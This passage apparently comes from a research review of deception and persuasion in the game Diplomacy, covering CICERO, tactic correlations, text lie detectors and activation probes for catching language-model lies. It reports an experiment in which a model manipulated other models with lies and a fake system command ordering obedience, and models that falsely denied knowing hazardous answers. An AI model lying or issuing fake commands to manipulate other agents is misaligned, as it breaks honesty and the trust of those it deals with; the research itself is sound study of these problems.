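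CICERO's victories don't show that it is persuasive. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO, in which three countries could send messages and four couldn't. Some of the three used normal English, some could send only messages about orders, and others sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication gained a country only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, which is well within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 more. People might respond to CICERO's messages differently from other copies of CICERO, but the program can win without being good at talking.

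### Eight negotiating tactics

Other researchers have asked which kinds of messages are associated with success. Jaidka and colleagues divided messages from the nine training games of the 2020 corpus into sentences and kept only those with at least five words. They based their categories on the traditional distinction between appeals to credibility, reason and emotion, and five online workers labelled each sentence. The researchers used only sentences from messages that senders had marked as truthful, so the labels can't show which tactics liars prefer.

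Li and colleagues turned these categories into eight tactics. They used a language model to label every message in 4,000 games between people on webDiplomacy, and compared each player's tactics with the change in how many supply centres the player held that game year.

| Tactic | Example from the 2020 corpus | Correlation with centres gained |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | "And I am committed to supporting Munich holding." | 0.24 |
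| Rapport | "Nah, I just needed some reassurance :)" | 0.20 |
| Sharing information | "That's not what Austria said to England" | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | "If you took Marseilles, I would be stronger against England" | 0.18 |
| Apology | "Ha! So sorry!! I meant that for France" | 0.18 |
| Compliment | "I didn't know that! Thanks!" | 0.15 |
| Reassurance | "You are my favorite." | 0.15 |
| Personal thoughts | "But in the interest of continued full disclosure, here's what I think" | 0.13 |

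Before using a model for the labelling, Li and colleagues compared several models' labels with those of three expert co-authors on 128 messages. The experts agreed with each other fairly well, averaging 0.68 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. The online workers agreed with the experts much less. The best model, Qwen3-8B prompted with both instructions and examples, reached moderate agreement with the experts on average. The model did best on apologies and compliments and worst on personal thoughts.

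Agreement on apologies is less impressive than it sounds because AC1 gives high scores when a label is rare, even if the model never finds it. If 5% of messages contained an apology and a model always answered "no", it would score about 0.95. Li and colleagues chose AC1 because the usual alternative can be misleadingly low for rare labels, but AC1, like accuracy in lie detection, can hide a failure to find rare cases. Precision and recall for each tactic would show how many apologies the model found.

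### Why the correlations don't show persuasion

All eight correlations are positive, which is a reason for caution. In these games, the amount of text players wrote was very strongly correlated with their use of each tactic, and an active, committed player will probably write more and play better.

Li and colleagues tried to correct for this with a regression that included the length of the messages. The coefficients for game moves and rapport were still positive (0.54 and 0.51), but those for sharing information (−0.15), reassurance (−0.25) and personal thoughts (−0.05) became negative. They conclude that players distrust emotional appeals, although their scheme classes rapport, which had a positive coefficient, as an emotional tactic. The coefficients are hard to interpret because the regression lets the effect of each tactic vary with message length. Unless the researchers adjusted the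 lengths first, −0.25 is the estimated effect of reassurance when message length is zero.

Even with a perfect correction for length, the direction of causation would be unclear. Successful players may attract more offers and so have more moves to discuss. A player who takes an ally's supply centre may apologise afterwards, and the same year's figures would include both the apology and the gain. The study also combines a player's messages to all the other players. If France compliments Italy all year and takes two centres from Germany by force, some of the gain is attributed to the compliments, even if Italy ignored them.

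The correlations are also small. The largest, 0.24, accounts for less than 6% of the variation in centres gained. Programs that used all the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome. These results show that how people talk is associated with how well they do, but not that any particular message changed someone's mind.

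An experiment that assigns the tactic can give better evidence of its effect. The 2026 version of *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes one in which every other country considered Turkey an enemy. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to win them over using one of six tactics, and ran each tactic 20 times with each of three models. An attempt succeeded if another country stopped rating Turkey as an enemy after one phase of talks.

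Sincere apologies and lies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, which almost never succeeded. Lies succeeded about 11% of the time, and a fake system command ordering the other player to obey succeeded about 31%. Because the researchers chose which method of persuasion to use, these differences are better evidence of cause than Li and colleagues' correlations. But the target was always Mistral-Small, a small model that may be unusually easy to fool with a fake command. The experiment also measured what the model said about Turkey, and a country could call Turkey neutral and still attack it.

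### Can training make models negotiate more like people?

Li and colleagues also compared people's messages with those of three language models. They took 1,000 negotiations from the webDiplomacy games and had each model write the next reply. For each set of replies, they calculated how often the eight tactics appeared per sentence and how far this was from the human average.

Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human messages. A version of Llama trained for step-by-step reasoning was furthest from them, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models had trouble with reassurance and personal thoughts. They tended to sound certain and rather formal, writing lines such as "Let us continue to work together". People hedged, teased and complained more. One player wrote, "as long as they die, I'm content".

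The researchers then trained the models further on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the player went on to gain supply centres. All three models moved closer to the human pattern. The reasoning model changed most, though its reported change was only 2.2% on one measure of distance, compared with 0.7% for Magistral. Rapport, compliments and apologies improved more than reassurance and personal thoughts.

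The trained models didn't play any games, so we don't know whether they became more persuasive. The training messages came from players who were gaining ground, though not necessarily because of what they wrote. Some had probably gained ground by lying. Meta's team paired such messages with the orders they seemed to promise, so that CICERO wouldn't learn to say one thing and plan another. Li and colleagues describe no similar step, and they measured only how closely the models' style matched people's, not whether the models' messages were honest.

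## Do the findings hold outside Diplomacy?

Nobody seems to have shown that a lie detector trained on Diplomacy messages works on anything else. The one large experiment that included the corpus couldn't settle the question, because the program trained on Diplomacy found no lies. Studies of other texts suggest that liars' wording varies a lot from one setting to another, so word cues from the game are unlikely to help much elsewhere. The corpora's findings about people, especially how readily players believe each other, may apply more widely.

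### Lie detection in other kinds of text

The broadest evidence comes from the 2026 meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues. They found 289 reports on programs that look for lies in written or transcribed statements, and pooled results for 3,653 programs on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), adjusted to an even split of lies and truths. Their main literature search ended in March 2025, and a second search in January 2026 added work from the rest of 2025.

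They describe 70–75% as a ceiling, partly because methods in which trained people score statements by hand reach about 70%. But the 74.4% is an average of every program the reports described, including weak ones built only for comparison. Some programs have done far better on particular datasets, such as the one that scored nearly 90% on hotel reviews.

Diplomacy can't have influenced that average much. The original 2020 study isn't one of the 289 reports, though at least two of them include detectors for the game's messages. *PU-Lie* gives F1 scores but not accuracy, so it probably didn't count towards the 74.4%. Velutharambath and Klinger report accuracy, so some of their Diplomacy results may have counted, but these would be a tiny share of the 3,653 programs.

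A second analysis estimated how accuracy varied with the researchers' choices, holding the other choices constant.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned representations of text, instead of counts of linguistic features | +1.5 points |
| Models of BERT's type, instead of simpler statistical models | +3.5 points |
| Large language models, instead of simpler statistical models | −1.2 points |
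| Testing on a different dataset, instead of on held-back parts of the same one | −4.7 points |
| Labels that rely on people following instructions to lie, instead of statements that researchers could check | +5.7 points |
| Experiments online, instead of in person | +18.5 points |

How researchers collected their data affected the results more than which program they used. Online experiments did better, possibly because their training sets were larger.

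The figure for large language models comes from 12 reports, all from 2025 or earlier. Most gave a model instructions without training it on labelled lies, so they show little about what current models could do.

Small differences in the table are also less certain than the published margins of error suggest, because the analysis allows for variation between reports and between datasets but not between programs within the same report. Its estimate of 12.8% accuracy for datasets whose labels rest on weak guesses about who was lying can't be taken literally, since reversing the answers of a program that scored this low would make it 87.2% accurate. Loconte and colleagues warn that nearly all of those labels come from one type of source, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the source.

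### What 74% accuracy means when lies are rare

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 74.4% of lies and 74.4% of truths. In 1,000 messages containing 50 lies, roughly the rate in Diplomacy, it would catch about 37 lies (0.744 × 50) and wrongly flag about 243 truths (0.256 × 950).

precision = 37 ÷ (37 + 243) = 13%

More than six out of seven accusations are wrong. If accuracy dropped by another 4.7 points on an unfamiliar kind of text, precision would fall to about 11%.

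Accuracy on an even split doesn't determine precision, though, because detectors can make different kinds of mistakes. Each of these detectors would score 74.4% on equal numbers of lies and truths:

| Detector | Lies caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950 truths) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about 90% of lies and 58.8% of truths | 45 | 391 | 10% |
| Right about 74.4% of both | 37 | 243 | 13% |
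| Right about 50% of lies and 98.8% of truths | 25 | 11 | 69% |

The last one would be by far the most useful for warning people where most messages are honest. CTRL-D, the detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built on CICERO's estimates, is a more extreme case. It would score only about 62% on an even split of lies and honest messages, but 19 of its 20 flags were right.

If the other Diplomacy results are converted to an even split of lies and truths using the estimated counts, the 2020 classifiers would score between 53% and 66%, and the players 57%. Peskov and colleagues had tuned their classifiers for data with few lies, so this comparison is somewhat unfair. But on their own test, a detector that was right about 74.4% of both lies and truths would also have scored higher, with a lie F1 of about 33 against 27 for their best classifier. Either Diplomacy lies are harder to spot than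 most, or many programs elsewhere succeed by detecting something other than lying.

### Has anyone tested a Diplomacy detector on other lies?

A 2023 experiment by Velutharambath and Klinger seems to be the only direct test of transfer that includes Diplomacy. They used 14 corpora containing 164,085 texts, including product reviews, opinion essays, interviews, trial testimony and games. They trained a copy of RoBERTa on each corpus and tested every copy on all 14.

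The copy trained on Diplomacy had a lie F1 of 0. Since it hadn't learned to recognise lies even in the game, the experiment can't show whether lies in Diplomacy resemble lies elsewhere.

A program could also be trained on another corpus and tested on Diplomacy, but its score would be hard to interpret. Calling every Diplomacy message a lie would give a lie F1 of only about 10, and a program that had learned something useful from essays or reviews could still score low enough to look like a failure.

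A collection of Mafia games from an online forum is the natural dataset to compare with Diplomacy because the language is similar. When words and short letter sequences are ranked by frequency in each dataset, the two rankings have a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The similarity is 0.42 between Diplomacy and *Box of Lies*, a television game in which celebrities describe hidden objects. But each Mafia text contains everything one player wrote in a game and is labeled with the player's secret role. These texts average 4,691 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 25 for a Diplomacy message, and RoBERTa can process only about 500 at a time. The copy of RoBERTa trained on Mafia also had an F1 of 0.

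Even the paper's examples of successful transfer are weaker than they look. The copy trained on a collection of hotel and appliance reviews had a lie F1 of 66 on a well-known set of hotel reviews, half of them fake. Calling every review in that set fake would score 67. The copy trained on the hotel set had an F1 of 76 on the hotel and appliance reviews. The paper's table lists 30% of those reviews as deceptive, but its text describes 30% as truthful. Calling them all deceptive would score 46 if the table is right and 82 if the text is right, so 76 could be good or poor.

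In Diplomacy, longer messages were more likely to be lies, as were longer stories in a radio quiz where panellists try to pass off invented news as real. In two collections of opinion essays, longer texts were more likely to be truthful, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.25. Using length as a sign of lying would therefore make a detector trained on Diplomacy less accurate on those essays. The word "I" was associated with lying in both Diplomacy and hotel reviews, but the correlation was 0.05 in the game and 0.33 in the reviews.

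Loconte and colleagues report an average loss of 4.7 points on new data, but programs can still fail completely on some kinds of lies. They cite earlier work in which programs that could recognise insincere opinions did no better than chance on lies about people's intentions. This matters for Diplomacy because many of its lies concern what a player intends to do next.

### Do lies leave traces in the text at all?

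Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that many successful detectors relied on signs of how researchers had collected the data. In 2025 they tested this with new texts in which the honest and dishonest writers had the same task. Their datasets didn't include Diplomacy.

Their first collection has 1,031 German arguments. Participants argued for a statement and afterwards reported whether they believed it. Arguing for something can change a person's mind, so the researchers changed the procedure for two later collections, with 968 German and 804 English texts. Each participant in these collections saw ten statements, such as "Camels store fat in their hump" and its false counterpart about water. They chose the one they believed most strongly, explained why, and then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite statement, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing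 arguments, though everyone received it, and told participants that their texts would appear on a public forum.

An argument counts as deceptive if it contradicts the writer's belief, whether or not it is factually correct. For example, someone who wrongly believes that camels store water in their humps is being deceptive when arguing that the humps store fat.

None of the usual linguistic cues had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. Programs trained on the two later collections scored close to chance. On one of the opinion collections, a fine-tuned model from the BERT family reached an F1 of nearly 80 for both lies and truths. The best scores for prompted language models on the new collections were between 53 and 57, apart from one misleadingly high score from a model that labeled everything deceptive. The larger models, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter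 Llama, did little better than the smaller ones, but all of these models are now old.

This is good evidence that dishonesty has no universal writing style. It is also evidence against length as a general cue. A length difference as large as the one in Diplomacy would have produced a correlation of about 0.22 in these evenly split collections, and the samples should have been large enough to detect it.

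The study is weaker evidence that nobody can detect lies from text, because its writers were producing something like a debating exercise for strangers and each reader saw only one argument. A Diplomacy player has to make a false promise fit everything they have already told the same person. Even if the message reads exactly like an honest one, an ally may notice a contradiction, ask a third player or work out what the sender would gain by breaking the promise.

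### Is lying in Diplomacy like lying elsewhere?

The best reason to learn from Diplomacy is that players decide for themselves when to lie. The same people write the lies and the truths, often within a single conversation, so a program can't succeed just by recognising where a text came from. That shortcut is a serious problem with the fake hotel reviews, which were used in 74 of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues analysed.

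Labels based on intent are also unusual. In 110 of the reports, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth and had little control over what they then wrote. In another 75, the researchers inferred who was lying from indirect evidence, such as other people's opinions. Only 36 used statements whose truth they could check, and even a check like that can't show whether a player meant a promise. In Diplomacy the labels come from the senders, although Velutharambath and colleagues describe game labels as following from the rules, as they do in Mafia. The senders' labels have their own weaknesses, but they record intent, which most datasets don't.

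Diplomacy players also often lie about future intentions and promises, and often embed lies in otherwise truthful accounts. Only three of the 289 reports focused on the first kind of lie, and only five on the second. Data from twelve Diplomacy games may therefore be more relevant than thousands of fake reviews for studying false promises to a business partner.

Diplomacy players have permission to lie. Everyone expects it, it can win the game, and the 2020 study gave a prize for it. A player who gets caught may lose an ally, but an employee who lies to a colleague can lose a job, and a witness who lies in court can go to prison. People facing such risks may lie less often, prepare more carefully or show more strain. Diplomacy players may also have little guilt to conceal, in which case a detector trained on their messages could not learn its signs.

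The most promising game features are also the hardest to use outside Diplomacy. A supplier who promises to deliver on Friday might gain by selling the goods to someone else, and the buyer might lose a lot by relying on the promise. In principle, one could calculate the equivalents of Bait, Switch and Edge for this promise. But CICERO could learn to estimate such values because Diplomacy has fixed rules, a visible board and a limited set of orders. The buyer would have to guess the supplier's other offers, its costs and how much it cares about its reputation. Even within the game, this method covers only a small part of the conversation, because fewer than 1.7% of all messages are lies about moves, according to Wongkamjan and colleagues.

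Outside games, earlier messages are more often available than game data such as supply centres. Clay and colleagues hope that using these messages will improve lie detection in other social settings. The idea makes sense because people do contradict themselves, but the evidence is weak even in Avalon and Diplomacy.

People's tendency to believe nearly everything they are told is the finding most likely to hold elsewhere. Laboratory studies have found the same bias, and people who don't expect to be deceived would probably be at least as trusting as Diplomacy players. Lie detection will also be difficult wherever most messages are honest, because even a small error rate on those messages produces many false alarms.

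### Why a language model's lies are a different problem

A detector for Diplomacy can use only a player's messages and the state of the game. With a language model, researchers can also examine activations, the numbers the network calculates as it processes text. A probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score for how likely a statement is to be a lie. It could in theory catch a lie that leaves no sign in the words.

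Researchers can also question a model again in ways they can't question a player. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no pressure to lie. In one test, models denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. One Llama model gave exactly the same reply, "I do not know the answer," in 78 lies and 112 honest answers, so no detector could separate the two groups using the reply alone. The researchers built a probe by comparing a model's activations on questions it could answer with its activations on questions nobody could answer. This probe separated the lies from the honest answers on two of the four models tested, and narrowly on a third.

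Probes still have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of lies, as text detectors do. In this test, an existing probe rated a lie as more likely to be a lie than an honest answer only 12% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. None of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues compared caught at least half the lies on any model when the cut-off allowed false alarms on 1% of honest answers.

Their definition also works better for facts than for promises. Researchers can test a model's knowledge of chemistry by asking it the same question many times. But CICERO makes a new plan after every message, so questioning it later wouldn't necessarily reveal the plan it had when it made a promise.
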